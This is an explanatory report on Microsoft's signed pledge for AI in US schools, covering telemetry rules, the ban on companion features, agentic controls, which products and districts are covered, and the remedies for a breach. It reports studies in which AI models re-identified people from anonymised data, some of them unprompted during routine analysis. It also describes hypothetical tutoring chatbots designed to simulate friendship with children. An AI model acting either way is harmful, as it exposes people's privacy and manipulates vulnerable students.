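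In Sparks' example, though, all the information comes from the content of documents and prompts, which is Covered Data. Microsoft may not train on it even after removing the names. The text experiments are therefore a good argument for the strictness of Principle 1, but they are weaker evidence about telemetry, at least if Microsoft collects only the kind of counts it describes.

An experiment in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It used anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released, each listing a user number, a film, a score and a date. For each target, the researchers copied as few as two ratings from that person's history, then shifted the dates by up to three weeks and changed about half the scores by one star. The AI model had to find the matching history among 1,000 without using the web. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded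 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for a conventional matching program designed by hand for the task and 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

A log of which features a student used, and when, has much the same structure. Suppose a classmate knows that Maya made flashcards late on Tuesday and took a quiz early on Thursday. If the telemetry groups each student's actions under a random number, those two facts might be enough to find her record and see everything else she did. If Microsoft keeps only daily totals for each district, there is no individual record. The risk depends heavily on this design choice, and the Standard has no specific rule about it.

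AI tools may also identify people by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of ten-record tables with one person in common and asked only for routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Instructions to protect privacy reduced these figures to 7% and zero. The tables were artificially simple, but the same could happen if an engineer used an AI tool to combine telemetry with other records.

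### What the Standard offers in reply

The best protection is the definition of telemetry, which covers only data that nobody could reasonably link to a student or teacher. Microsoft cannot meet this definition just by deleting names, and less data should qualify as re-identification gets easier. If a record doesn't qualify, the rule for doubtful cases favours treating it as student data, and Microsoft would then have to apply all the protections for Covered Data.

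The definition does not specify when Microsoft must apply the test. A record that is anonymous when Microsoft collects it may become identifiable later as AI models improve. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, before any masking, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, and a July 2026 model identified 95%. If Microsoft has to test telemetry only once, records that later become identifiable could still count as telemetry. A sensible reading would require Microsoft to keep testing the data for as long as it holds it, but the agreement does not explicitly require this.

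It also does not contain a general ban on trying to re-identify people, though the ban on using telemetry to build profiles of individual users would rule out many of the reasons for trying. Other protections apply only to Covered Data, as this comparison shows.

| Rule | Covered Data | Telemetry Data |
|---|---|---|
| Training generative AI models | Banned, apart from the safety exception | Banned |
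| Training other kinds of AI model | Banned, apart from the safety exception | No specific rule |
| Improving products | Banned | Allowed |
| Advertising | Banned | Banned |
| Sale | Banned | No specific rule |
| Deletion | Within 180 days of a district initiating it, with exceptions | No deadline |
| Signed annual statement about training | On request | Not included |

The permission to improve products is also hard to reconcile with the ban on training generative models. Suppose telemetry shows that students tend to abandon quizzes after five questions. Microsoft could redesign the quiz screen without changing the model. But rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions so that it produces shorter quizzes would count as training under the Standard's broad definition. Microsoft might reply that the agreement allows this as a product improvement.

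None of this suggests that Microsoft is misusing telemetry, and it has to collect some to find and fix crashes. But a family or district would find it hard to check for misuse. Microsoft must tell districts what categories of Covered Data it processes and how long it keeps them, but it has no equivalent duty for telemetry. Its fact sheet does not mention telemetry. There, Microsoft tells families that customer data "cannot be sold or used for ads or product development", which is accurate for Covered Data but leaves out the telemetry that Microsoft may use to improve its products.

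Districts may ask Microsoft to exceed the Standard in their own agreements to try to close these gaps. They could ask for a list of the telemetry each product collects, a promise not to re-identify anyone, and a date by which Microsoft deletes old records. Microsoft does not have to agree, but these terms would not stop it from fixing faults or planning capacity.

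## How must the AI tools behave towards students?

Microsoft may not offer chatbot features designed to act as a student's friend, and it must let districts switch off features that take actions for students. It must also make its educational products accessible and disclose known gaps in how well they work for different groups. The Standard requires only that a person be able to review decisions that schools make with AI, not that anyone actually review them. The Academy must teach educators not to use AI for certain purposes, such as discipline, but that list does not itself bind Microsoft or districts.

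### Children's attachment to chatbots

Many teenagers already use chatbots for company. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, nearly three in four had used an AI companion, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Futurism reported that 31% found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. A third used companions for social interaction and relationships, including 12% for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Education Week (2025) reported that a quarter of those who had used companions had shared personal information with them, such as their real name, location or secrets.

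However, 80% of teenagers put real friendships first and half distrusted AI's advice, although younger teens trusted AI companions more than older teens did. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which asked about chatbots generally, found that 16% of teens had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

We can learn little about Microsoft's school products from these figures. In a presentation of the Common Sense Media survey, Michael Robb noted that it did not cover homework helpers. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that only 14% of teens had ever used Microsoft Copilot, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. The ban therefore looks mainly preventive, since it stops Microsoft from bringing into schools a kind of product that teenagers mostly find elsewhere.

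### The ban on companion features

Principle 4 of the National Academy for AI Instruction's text bans "companion-style or relationship-oriented features" that are designed to do any of the following:

- foster emotional attachment or dependency
- keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires
- simulate friendship
- encourage users to disclose sensitive information

The ban protects everyone who uses the products under a district's agreement, including teachers. But it covers a feature only if the feature is companion-style or relationship-oriented and Microsoft designed it for one of these purposes. The Standard does not define either term. ABC News described the ban more broadly, as covering AI companions "or features" with such aims. Under the signed wording, a quiz game with no personality would probably be allowed even if Microsoft had designed it to keep students playing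 for hours.

The words "designed to" make the rule depend on Microsoft's purpose. Microsoft breaks the rule if it builds a chatbot to simulate friendship, even if no student is deceived, but not if a lonely student grows attached to an ordinary tutoring chatbot. This is a reasonable ban because a company has more control over what it builds than over how each child reacts. However, violations are harder to prove because Microsoft holds most of the evidence about why it built a feature.

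A district could still argue from how the product behaves. For example, Microsoft would find it difficult to explain why a mathematics tutor tells children that it misses them. The district could also cite the Standard's guiding principle, which is to protect students, families and educators when in doubt. But unlike in the safety exception, the Standard doesn't put the burden of proof on Microsoft here, and it doesn't require Microsoft to measure whether students are becoming attached.

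Microsoft's description of a product also does not determine whether it acts as a friend to students. For example, Microsoft has called its Study and Learn Agent an "AI-powered learning companion", but the agent is a chatbot that helps students revise.

### A chatbot that asks for another session

Suppose Leo, who is nine, finishes ten fraction problems with a tutoring chatbot. It tells him he got eight right, praises him for checking his work, and suggests that he practise the other two tomorrow. The Standard almost certainly allows this, because the praise is about his work and the next session has a learning purpose.

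Suppose the chatbot tells Leo that he is its favourite person to talk to and that it will be sad if he leaves. If Microsoft designed it to do this, the feature simulates friendship and is banned. If the model produced the message unexpectedly, Microsoft could reply that it had not designed such a feature. That defence would be weaker if teachers reported the messages and Microsoft did nothing.

The hardest case is a chatbot that warns Leo he will lose his ten-day streak if he doesn't come back tomorrow. Microsoft already uses streaks in Reading Coach, its reading-practice program for children. Children earn badges for reading three, five and ten days in a row, and every 20 minutes of reading unlocks a new character or setting for AI-generated stories, according to Microsoft's *Earning badges and unlocking story elements with Reading Coach*. Microsoft's product page, *Reading Coach*, advertises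 these rewards as "driving continuous engagement". The coach is a character, by default a sun called Sunny, according to Microsoft's *Getting Started with educator preview features in Reading Coach*.

Reading Coach probably complies. Giving a child a badge doesn't create a friendship, and because reading is the learning task, it is hard to argue that another 20 minutes of it is longer than the task requires. Microsoft's *Positive impacts of Reading Coach* reports that the rewards get reluctant readers to practise more, and that several educators saw gains of one or two levels on classroom tests within two to three months. The children were also getting other help, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the program. Parents can fairly complain that streaks make children feel obliged to return, but the companion ban mostly doesn't address this. The case against Microsoft would be stronger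 if Sunny pleaded with children to keep their streaks.

### Features that act for a student

Agentic features take actions for a user, such as sending messages, submitting work, changing settings or making purchases. Districts must be able to disable all agentic features for students. Those that take consequential actions outside Microsoft's systems on a student's behalf must stay off until an authorized district administrator turns them on.

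For example, a feature that submits a student's essay through another company's learning platform must be off by default. If it submits the essay through Microsoft Teams, the rule does not apply because the action stays within Microsoft's systems, although the consequences for the student are much the same.

Another sentence in the same clause may close this gap. It allows "any such capability" to be enabled only with the district's explicit approval, limited permissions, appropriate human oversight and a complete log of what the feature does. If this covers every agentic feature, those that act inside Microsoft's systems also need approval. The Academy's checklist applies these conditions only to external actions, which suggests the narrower reading. A district that does not want AI submitting work should check the settings for actions both inside and outside Microsoft's systems.

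Safety features can stay on by default. For instance, software could flag a student's threatening message for staff, but it could not contact the police by itself unless the district had approved controls for that.

### Crises and wrong answers

Microsoft must "evaluate risk mitigations" for content about self-harm, suicide, sexual content, abuse, violence and other high-risk topics likely to come up in schools. This includes protocols for a crisis involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

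"Evaluate" is a weak verb for such a serious subject. The Standard does not specify what a chatbot must do when a student writes that she wants to die, whether anyone at her school must be told, or how quickly. Microsoft is more specific about its consumer Copilot. Jackson and Benn write in *Safe Participation Framework* that it directs users to crisis resources when it detects a risk of self-harm, reminds them to take breaks and has guardrails against delusional output. Microsoft's school products may well have similar measures, but the Standard does not explicitly require any of them. The Academy must review the crisis protocols before it uses a product itself, and a district would be wise to ask for the same documents.

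AI products must carry clear, age-appropriate notices that their output may be incorrect. They must also make clear to students and teachers that they are using AI, though one notice at the start of a session is enough if the AI remains clearly identified. Microsoft may not intentionally build a system that generates content the company knows to be materially false or misleading. An ordinary mistake does not break this rule as long as Microsoft has reasonable safeguards and acts when it learns of a significant problem.

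### Controls by age and grade

Districts must be able to turn educational products on or off by grade, age and intended use, and to apply tighter settings for children under 13. The Standard sets no minimum age of its own, so a district could give a product to six-year-olds without breaching this rule, provided it had dealt with any parental consent the law requires.

Microsoft sets some limits itself. It offers the Study and Learn Agent only to students aged 13 or over, and keeps Copilot Chat off for school students until an administrator enables it, according to Microsoft's *Study and Learn*. Administrators can also restrict students to Study and Learn, which coaches them through a problem and is meant to avoid simply giving the answer. This setting blocks the general-purpose Copilot features, including those in Copilot Chat in the Edge browser, THE Journal reports. It is Microsoft's most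 direct response to the worry that AI will do students' work for them, but it applies only if the district chooses it, which the Standard does not require.

### What human oversight means

Under Principle 4, AI may not make decisions for educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". The words "allowing for" suggest that review or approval must be possible but need not happen.

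A program might move pupils between reading groups every Friday and let their teacher see each change, read the reasons and reverse it. This allows for meaningful review, so Microsoft has met its obligation even if the teacher never checks the changes. If the program hid its changes or gave her no practical way to undo them, Microsoft would have broken the rule.

Microsoft tells schools in its fact sheet that "High-risk decisions require human review." This is stronger than the signed text because it implies that somebody will actually check, but narrower because the signed text covers all decisions. A district that wants a person to check every decision about, say, special education has to make that its own policy.

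The principle's title also includes "explainability", but the duties are about explaining products in general. Microsoft must publish a plain-language account of how the products generate output, a summary of the data used to train the models, and their known limitations and failures. A teacher could learn from this that a model is unreliable at marking poetry, but not why it gave a particular student's poem a six.

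### Forbidden classroom uses

Principle 4 also lists uses of AI that are prohibited with "no exceptions". The sentence that introduces the list commits only the Academy, which must teach educators that they cannot use AI in these ways. The list does not ban Microsoft from selling such tools or schools from using them, and the Standard imposes no duties on districts.

Some of Microsoft's other duties overlap with the list, as the table shows.

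| Use the Academy must teach against | Related limit on Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Automated grading without human review | The product must allow for review or prior approval |
| Automated decisions or recommendations about discipline, based on AI analysis of behaviour | The product must allow for review or prior approval of decisions; no specific rule on recommendations |
| Automated placement, such as course selection, ability grouping or special education referrals | The product must allow for review or prior approval |
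| Emotional or psychological assessment of students or educators | No collection of biometric data, including to infer emotions, unless the district approves |
| Surveillance of students or educators to predict behaviour | No behavioural tracking or long-term profiling unless the district approves |

A principal who used a chatbot to recommend suspensions would go against the Academy's teaching but would not breach the Standard. She might never have heard the teaching, because the Academy expects to reach only a small share of US teachers. New York City's rules for staff are stricter. For example, they forbid AI grading entirely, while the Academy's list permits it if a person reviews the result. Other districts could make the list binding on their staff by adopting it as policy.

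### Accessibility and fairness

Principle 8 requires Microsoft to build accessibility into its products. They must work with screen readers and keyboard navigation, caption audio and video, support text-to-speech and dictation, and offer translation for students learning English.

Microsoft must also test its tools across diverse groups of students. It may deploy a tool that performs materially worse for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners only if it discloses the known limitations and presents a plan to fix them. For example, Microsoft could release a reading program that gives fluent readers lower scores when they have a Spanish accent, as long as it provided a warning and a plan. The Standard does not set a deadline for completing the plan or define "materially worse".

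The privacy rules make this testing harder. The most realistic way to find out whether the program misjudges accents would be to check its scores on recordings of the students who use it. But those recordings are Covered Data, so Microsoft isn't allowed to use them for this. It needs other material, such as licensed recordings or synthetic data, which may not match conditions in a noisy classroom. The strict ban in Principle 1 is probably justified despite this drawback.

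Students on the same subscription must get the same features, so a family cannot buy its child a better version of the tutor. But a richer district can still buy a more expensive subscription for all its students. Microsoft must also give students, families and educators a way to report bias, accessibility failures or harm.

### The equity study

Within 12 months, Microsoft must fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. If the period runs from signing, it ends on 7 September 2027. It is unclear whether the study must be finished by then or only funded, and peer review alone can take many months. The Standard does not specify a budget.

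The researchers have unusually strong protections for company-funded work. The Academy or an independent academic institution selects them, and they control the questions, methods, conclusions and publication. Microsoft's scientists may advise, but the company may not choose or remove the researchers, or edit, delay or suppress what they write. One weakness is that the Academy receives money from Microsoft. Having a university select the researchers would avoid that problem.

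The researchers may use public or licensed datasets, properly authorized studies, privacy-protected aggregate findings or synthetic data. The study clause does not authorize Microsoft to collect or infer sensitive facts about students, such as race or disability, for the study. The researchers might therefore need to recruit volunteers to compare how well a product works for students with and without dyslexia. The clause does not require Microsoft to fix problems the researchers find, but publishing them would make it harder for the company to keep deploying the affected product without a disclosure and a plan. Only the Academy and the AFT can enforce Microsoft's promise to fund the study.

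## Which products and schools does the pledge cover?

The pledge covers generative AI tools that Microsoft makes mainly for education, and only in US schools and districts that have asked for the terms. Teach and the Study and Learn Agent almost certainly qualify. General products such as Word, Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot do not qualify, even when a school pays for them. Copilot Chat, which millions of teachers and students use, is probably excluded too, though the wording is ambiguous.

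### The definition of an educational product

Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's text, a service or feature has to meet three conditions to count as an educational product:

- It uses generative AI to produce output.
- Microsoft designed and marketed it primarily for students, educators and administrators.
- People sign in to use it under an agreement between their school and Microsoft.

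The definition excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance, including those that schools license. A student who writes an essay in Word, stores it in OneDrive and sends it to her teacher in Outlook has not used an educational product, even if she was signed in to her school account.

The second condition requires both design and marketing, so advertising an office tool to schools is not enough to bring it under the Standard. Selling it under an education licence does not change this.

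The third condition rules out personal accounts. The Standard doesn't cover a student who uses Copilot at home under her own account, whatever her district has signed. The same presumably goes for the free year of Microsoft 365 Premium that Microsoft offered college students early in 2026, because the subscription belongs to the student, not the university.

The Standard also does not cover most other companies' products. Its security rules extend to data processed by another company only where that company works as Microsoft's subcontractor, although Sparks wrote that they would extend to data processed by vendors such as Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, and PowerSchool, which sells software for student records. If a district buys Khanmigo directly from Khan Academy, the Standard does not cover it, even if the chatbot runs on Microsoft's cloud.

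Privacy laws and the district's ordinary contract with Microsoft still apply to products outside the Standard, but the district cannot rely on the ten principles for those products.

### Microsoft's school products

Neither the agreement nor Microsoft's fact sheet lists the products covered. The table shows whether each of Microsoft's main products for schools fits the definition, judging by the company's descriptions.

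| Product | What it does | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Teach | Drafts lesson plans, quizzes and rubrics for teachers | Almost certainly |
| Study and Learn Agent | Coaches and quizzes students aged 13 or over | Almost certainly |
| Reading Coach | Generates stories for children to practise reading | Almost certainly |
| Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress | Give feedback on public speaking | Yes, by implication |
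| Learning Zone | Helps teachers create and run interactive lessons | Probably, on a school account |
| Other Learning Accelerators | Help students practise skills such as searching the web | Only if they use generative AI |
| Copilot Notebooks | Turns a student's own materials into study guides | Uncertain |
| Copilot Chat | Answers questions and drafts text on any subject | Probably not |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Assists with work across Microsoft's office programs | Almost certainly not |
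| Word, Teams, OneDrive and Bing | General office, storage and search products | No |

The definition covers "services or features", so a feature made for schools can qualify even if the product around it does not. Teach and the Study and Learn Agent can therefore qualify even though both run inside the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Microsoft also describes the two agents as "built for education" and contrasts them with "a single general tool adapted for multiple audiences", so it would be hard for the company to argue later that they were workplace software. A Teams feature that drafts rubrics for teachers could also be covered, even though Teams itself is not.

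The Learning Accelerators are a family of practice tools that includes Reading Coach, Search Coach and Speaker Coach. The signed text names only two of Microsoft's AI tools for schools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, in the note that exempts them from the list of prohibited data practices. The exemption would be unnecessary if the Standard did not otherwise cover them. They mainly analyse speech, which is not an obvious case of generative AI, so the parties may have read the first condition broadly.

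Read strictly, the pledge would cover a tool that writes stories for a child but not one that only records the child reading aloud and counts mistakes, although the recording is more sensitive than the story.

Learning Zone is a Windows app in which teachers build lessons with AI and watch students work through them live. At first, teachers could create lessons only on a Copilot+ PC, a laptop powerful enough to run AI models itself. In June, Microsoft (2026) made the app available on all Windows 11 devices for a one-year trial. The app is made for schools, but a teacher who tried it with a personal account would not be using it under her district's agreement.

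### Copilot Chat and Copilot Notebooks

Copilot Chat is the most important doubtful case because, according to Microsoft, millions of educators, staff and students aged 13 or over use it.

A district could reasonably argue that the pledge covers it. Microsoft has promoted it to teachers in *Meet your AI assistant for education* and has put the Study and Learn Agent into it. The district could also cite the Standard's "when in doubt" principle.

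But Microsoft offers essentially the same version of Copilot Chat to businesses, and the definition covers only products primarily designed for education. Copilot Chat also fits the exclusion of "workplace-assistance products" well. A general instruction to protect students can help clarify an unclear phrase, but it probably can't override an express exclusion.

This is confusing for students. Suppose Maya, the 15-year-old with the biology notes, pastes them into the Study and Learn Agent and asks for a quiz. The Standard protects her notes there. If she then pastes them into ordinary Copilot Chat, in the same app and under the same account, the Standard probably no longer protects them, and she would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

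A district can largely avoid this by restricting students to Study and Learn, which the Standard almost certainly covers.

It is also unclear whether the pledge covers Copilot Notebooks, which could hold more student data. Microsoft added it to school licences in June at no extra cost, as an "AI-powered workspace built around their own materials". Sparks points out that students could upload large amounts of classwork to it over a year. Microsoft's description for schools is entirely about studying, which supports the case for coverage. However, businesses use Notebooks too, so it may well count as a general productivity tool.

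Microsoft could remove most of these doubts by publishing a list of covered products. The family guide is the natural place for it, since the Standard requires the guide to describe the features of the educational products. But a district could not rely on the guide as a promise, because under the agreement such materials are not "representations made to any EDU Customer". A district that wants Copilot Chat or Notebooks covered should have the product named in its own contract. The Academy's form for its own use of Microsoft's tools has a line for the name and version of each product.

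### Which schools can ask

The signed pledge requires Microsoft to offer the protections to any "educational entity located in the United States" that licenses its educational products. On an ordinary reading, that includes charter schools, private schools, colleges and universities, though Microsoft's publicity refers mostly to school districts. The pledge does not cover schools abroad, where Microsoft sells many of the same tools.

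The licence holder, which for most public schools is the district, must make the request. Parents and teachers cannot opt in for their own children or classes, but they can press the district to do so.

### How a district gets the terms

A district must request the Standard's protections, which it can do at any time. Microsoft must have a "clear, simple, and expeditious process" for requests, and the process should be easy to find. Microsoft must then "work diligently" to add the terms to the district's agreement, but the Standard sets no deadline.

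The fact sheet contains no request form, contact address or model clause, so a district would presumably start with its Microsoft account manager or the reseller that supplies its licences. THE Journal reports that the district does not have to buy anything else.

The terms can go into the district's data privacy agreement, its licensing agreement or a separate addendum. They don't have to match the Standard word for word, as long as they protect the district at least as well. Districts therefore don't need a new contract, but someone has to compare Microsoft's proposed wording with the Standard.

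Many districts already have a privacy agreement that they could amend to add the new protections. For example, Northshore School District in Washington state made a *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* with Microsoft in 2024. It is a state version of a standard form and covers student data under laws such as FERPA. Any stricter terms in an existing agreement would still apply, because the Standard cannot reduce protections that a district already has. The Standard also recommends specifying which document controls if the two conflict.

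Microsoft does not appear to have written the protections into every district's contract, although Smith said every district would be covered automatically. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists amendments to its standard licence terms, including the sections on privacy and security, and no entry up to 15 November mentions the Standard.

### How many districts have opted in

A month after the terms became available, Spelhaug told Keierleber that about two dozen districts were interested. This is the only public figure, and it does not show how many districts have adopted the terms, because interest could mean anything from an email to a contract awaiting signature.

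The United States has roughly 13,000 public school districts, so even if all the interested ones signed, they would make up fewer than one in 500. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, since many districts mainly use Google's products and have less reason to ask. A few very large districts could also account for a lot of students. A month is also a short time for a public body that may need its lawyers, and perhaps its board, to approve a contract change.

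Still, the number is small, given that the terms are free and Microsoft has agreed to encourage districts to adopt them. For now, the Standard's contractual protections probably don't cover most American students who use Microsoft's educational products.

### What the district still has to do

A district that opts in still has to configure the products. Microsoft acts as the district's processor for most of this data, so it supplies the controls and the district decides how to use them.

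| Task | What Microsoft provides | What is left to the district |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for children under 13 | A way to record who has consent | Getting any consent the law requires, or disabling products |
| Settings by grade and age | Switches for each product, with tighter settings for under-13s | Choosing the settings and keeping ages accurate |
| Retention | Tools to set periods and delete data | Deciding how long to keep prompts and replies |
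| Memory | A way to disable it | Disabling it unless retention and deletion controls cover it |

Each of these takes practical work. If three parents in a class of nine-year-olds refuse consent for Reading Coach, for example, the district has to block their children's accounts and the teacher has to find another way for those children to practise.

Age-based settings depend on the district's records. For Copilot Chat, Microsoft asks administrators to identify their organization as a school system and check the age group recorded for each user. If a 12-year-old's record has the wrong age group, she could get a tool meant for older students. Microsoft's *Manage Copilot Chat availability* advises schools to sign in with a test student account afterwards to confirm that the settings work.

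Administrators also need to check who can open which files. Copilot can make existing file-sharing mistakes more visible, so Microsoft recommends finding and correcting them. Better terms on AI training would not prevent this kind of exposure. For example, if a counsellor once saved her notes in a folder that the whole school could open, a student might now come across them by asking Copilot an innocent question.

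Two districts could therefore sign identical terms and end up with quite different protection, even if Microsoft complies fully in both. For example, one might turn memory off and delete conversations after 30 days, while the other might keep every conversation until graduation.

### The Academy's 25 steps

The Standard's 25-step checklist gives some idea of the work involved. The Academy wrote it for its own use, and its privacy officer must confirm every step before the Academy tests a product with real data, deploys it or turns on a materially new feature. Districts don't have to follow the checklist, but it is the closest thing in the agreement to a set of instructions.

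About half of the steps consist of checking Microsoft's paperwork. The privacy officer has to review what data the product collects, where Microsoft stores it and which subcontractors handle it. She also looks at evidence on security, accessibility and fairness, and at the protocols for students in crisis.

Other steps concern configuration, including the four tasks in the table above. The privacy officer must also test some of Microsoft's claims. In step 13 she tries the tools for deleting data and inspecting logs, and in step 24 she runs a test export to check that the Academy could leave the service.

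The Academy still has to train educators in what they may and may not use the product for, give families the required notices before launch, and decide who will do what in the first 72 hours after a data breach. After that, it has ten tasks to repeat every year, including retraining educators on anything that has changed and confirming that data has been deleted once it reaches its time limit.

A large district with its own privacy lawyers could manage this, but in a small one the whole list might fall to a technology director who also repairs the laptops. That district could reasonably start with the age, memory and retention settings, since those affect students immediately, and share the document review with neighbouring districts or a state agency.

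Some steps would be hard for any district to copy. Step 12 calls for evidence such as Microsoft's plans for improving security and the results of penetration tests, in which outside experts try to break into a system. The Standard promises those documents only to the Academy, so a district that wants them should ask for access when it negotiates its terms.

Step 20 of the checklist could also mislead districts. It refers to "required 30-day notices" in connection with new features and controls, but the ten principles do not require 30 days' notice of a new feature and leave the timing to each district's existing agreement. A district that wants a month to decide whether to switch on a new AI tool should write that period into its contract.

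## What can a district or the union do if Microsoft breaks the agreement?

A district that has added the terms to its contract can cancel over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, ask a court to stop the misuse, and claim damages. Microsoft's standard contracts cap those damages, typically at a year's fees. The Academy and the AFT can demand a fix, go to court and publicly remove Microsoft from the Standard. Families get no contractual rights. Discovering a breach may be harder than acting on one, because the Standard gives nobody outside Microsoft a general right to check whether the company is following the ten principles.

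### What a district can do

For districts that have adopted the terms, the National Academy for AI Instruction's text mentions damages and the right to terminate for an "uncured material breach". Roughly, a breach is material if it deprives the other side of an important part of what it bargained for, and uncured if the party at fault has not fixed it in the time allowed.

Both remedies depend on the district's own agreement with Microsoft, which it may have signed years ago. The Standard does not set a fine for violations or raise the limits on liability in existing contracts, so what a district could recover depends largely on the terms of that agreement.

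The Campus and School Agreement that Microsoft (2020) made with the University of North Texas System gives an idea of the usual terms. It uses a standard form from 2018 that also covers school districts, though newer contracts may differ. Its main terms on breach are:

- Either side can end an enrolment, the document under which the customer orders products, if the other commits a material breach. It must normally give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem.
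- For online services, Microsoft's liability for any one incident cannot exceed what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.
- For free products, the limit is $5,000.
- Neither side owes indirect, consequential or punitive damages.

The form lifts these limits for breaches of confidentiality but keeps them for anything involving customers' data, which would include students' prompts. Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement of March 2019 has a similar cap and the same $5,000 limit for free products.

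Suppose a district with 30,000 students pays $240,000 a year for a service. The most it could recover for one incident involving that service is $240,000, or $8 per student. It would also have to prove a direct loss, such as the cost of replacing the product. If Microsoft trained a model on students' essays, the district might not have lost any money.

The $5,000 limit could also matter because schools get some AI tools at no extra charge as part of a larger licence. Microsoft could argue that such a tool is free, and the district could reply that it paid for the licence. Settling this in the contract would be better than settling it in court.

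A district's most useful remedy is therefore probably an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The cap on damages does not limit injunctions. The Standard also confirms that a district can seek an injunction without waiting for Microsoft to attempt a fix, if it reasonably needs the order to stop prohibited AI training, unlawful use of data or a material threat to students' safety.

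Districts can try to negotiate better terms. The University of North Texas System got an addendum of custom terms that overrides the standard form where the two conflict. A district could ask for a higher liability cap for violations of the training ban, or for a clause that counts the cost of investigating a violation and notifying families as direct damages. Microsoft doesn't have to agree, and a small district has little bargaining power.

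### What the Academy and the AFT can do

The AFT is not listed as a party to the agreement, but the text gives it most of the same enforcement rights as the Academy. If either believes that Microsoft has broken the agreement, the procedure is as follows:

1. The two sides discuss in good faith how to put things right.
2. Microsoft gets a reasonable time to fix the problem, depending on how complex and risky it is.
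3. If they disagree about whether there was a breach, how long the fix should take or whether it worked, senior representatives from each side must consult.
4. If a material or repeated breach remains unresolved, the Academy or the AFT may revoke Microsoft's participation in the Standard and pursue other legal remedies.

As long as Microsoft has started on a fix and is working on it diligently, the Academy and the AFT cannot revoke its participation just because the work is unfinished. Gioino's report that Microsoft must fix security issues "within a set deadline" is true of the more serious weaknesses that outside testers find, but there is no fixed deadline for breaches of the agreement in general. The Academy and the AFT can still seek an urgent injunction on the same grounds as a district.

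After a revocation, Microsoft must immediately stop claiming to participate in the Standard. The Academy and the AFT may announce the revocation and describe the reasons in general terms, but they may not present a disputed matter as settled. They must normally give Microsoft at least five business days to comment on a draft of the announcement. Microsoft must then include the announcement on its public trust page, where it lists its certifications, recent audit summaries and known security incidents affecting education customers.

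Revocation doesn't cancel the protections in districts' contracts or shut off any product in classrooms. Under the signed text, someone has to decide to pause or end AI use, though Microsoft's fact sheet could make this sound automatic when it tells schools that providers fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended". The Academy can pause its own use of a product if Microsoft fails to supply required documents, and a district can terminate its own agreement.

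The Academy would probably lose little money from a breach, so it could not expect much in damages. Bad publicity is a more serious threat to Microsoft, especially while school boards are deciding whether to allow AI in class. It is also the main penalty Microsoft would face for breaking its promises to publish materials for families and fund the equity study.

Microsoft also agreed to defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or user sues them over the use of an educational product, and to pay any judgment or settlement it approves. The Standard doesn't offer districts the same protection. Under the 2018 form, Microsoft defends customers against claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. As far as the law allows, the customer must defend Microsoft against claims that the customer's use of a product broke the law or harmed someone.

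If a family sued Microsoft over advice a school chatbot gave their child, Microsoft might therefore ask the district to defend Microsoft in the suit. State law may prevent a public school district from promising this, but a district's lawyers should look for this clause when they add the Standard's terms.

### What families can do

The enforcement clauses name only the Academy, the AFT and customers, and the 2018 form rules out rights for third parties. A parent therefore can't sue Microsoft for breach of contract if the company trains a model on her child's essays, even if the district has adopted the terms. An individual teacher can't either, although the AFT could take up the matter in its own right.

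Families can press the district to act. They can ask whether it has adopted the terms and request a copy of the contract under their state's public records law. Texas requires the University of North Texas System to post its contracts with private vendors online, so anyone can read its agreement with Microsoft.

The Standard also leaves families' existing legal rights intact. Families can complain to the Federal Trade Commission or their state's attorney general, either of which may treat a broken public promise about privacy as a deceptive business practice. The regulator would decide whether to pursue the complaint.

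### Certificates and audits

The "Third-Party Audits" passage in Principle 5 requires certifications, in which outside assessors examine how a company manages security, privacy or AI. Microsoft must hold each certification or be pursuing it by a stated date. The agreement lists each certification's status at signing.

| Certification | What it covers | Status at signing |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether security controls worked over a period of time | Renewed 30 September 2025, with a bridge letter through August 2026 |
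| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | Expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 27701 | How it manages personal data | Expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 42001 | How it manages AI | Not obtained for educational products; target 31 December 2027 |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Security of cloud services for federal agencies | Not available for Microsoft's education products |

The lack of ISO 42001 certification matters more than the lack of FedRAMP authorization, because ISO 42001 is the only certification on the list that is specifically about AI. If Microsoft meets its target, it will get the certificate almost 16 months into a two-year agreement. The Standard requires FedRAMP authorization only where a particular customer or use does, and few school districts are likely to need it.

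A bridge letter is a company's own assurance that its controls have not changed materially since the last audit. The one listed for SOC 2 expired a week before the agreement was signed. The gap was probably a matter of timing, since the next annual report was due within weeks, but a district should ask for the newer report. It should also check that the certificates cover the AI tools it uses, because the entries for the first three refer to Microsoft 365 in general.

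Even a full set of certificates would not show that Microsoft was keeping its promises to schools. An ISO 27001 assessor might check that only authorized engineers can open a database of students' prompts, but would not normally check whether one of those engineers had copied the prompts into a training set, or whether a chatbot was pretending to be a child's friend. Microsoft's entries for COPPA and FERPA are even weaker evidence because they are the company's own statements about the law.

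Sparks reported that Smith said at the September briefing that the agreement needed to "have teeth", including audit provisions. The agreement's audit provisions are narrow. The Academy can request current audit reports and query the logs of who has accessed data. Confidentiality, security and legal privilege limit any audit of Microsoft's records on the safety exception. The signed annual statement about training is only Microsoft's own word, although a senior officer would take a considerable risk by signing a false one.

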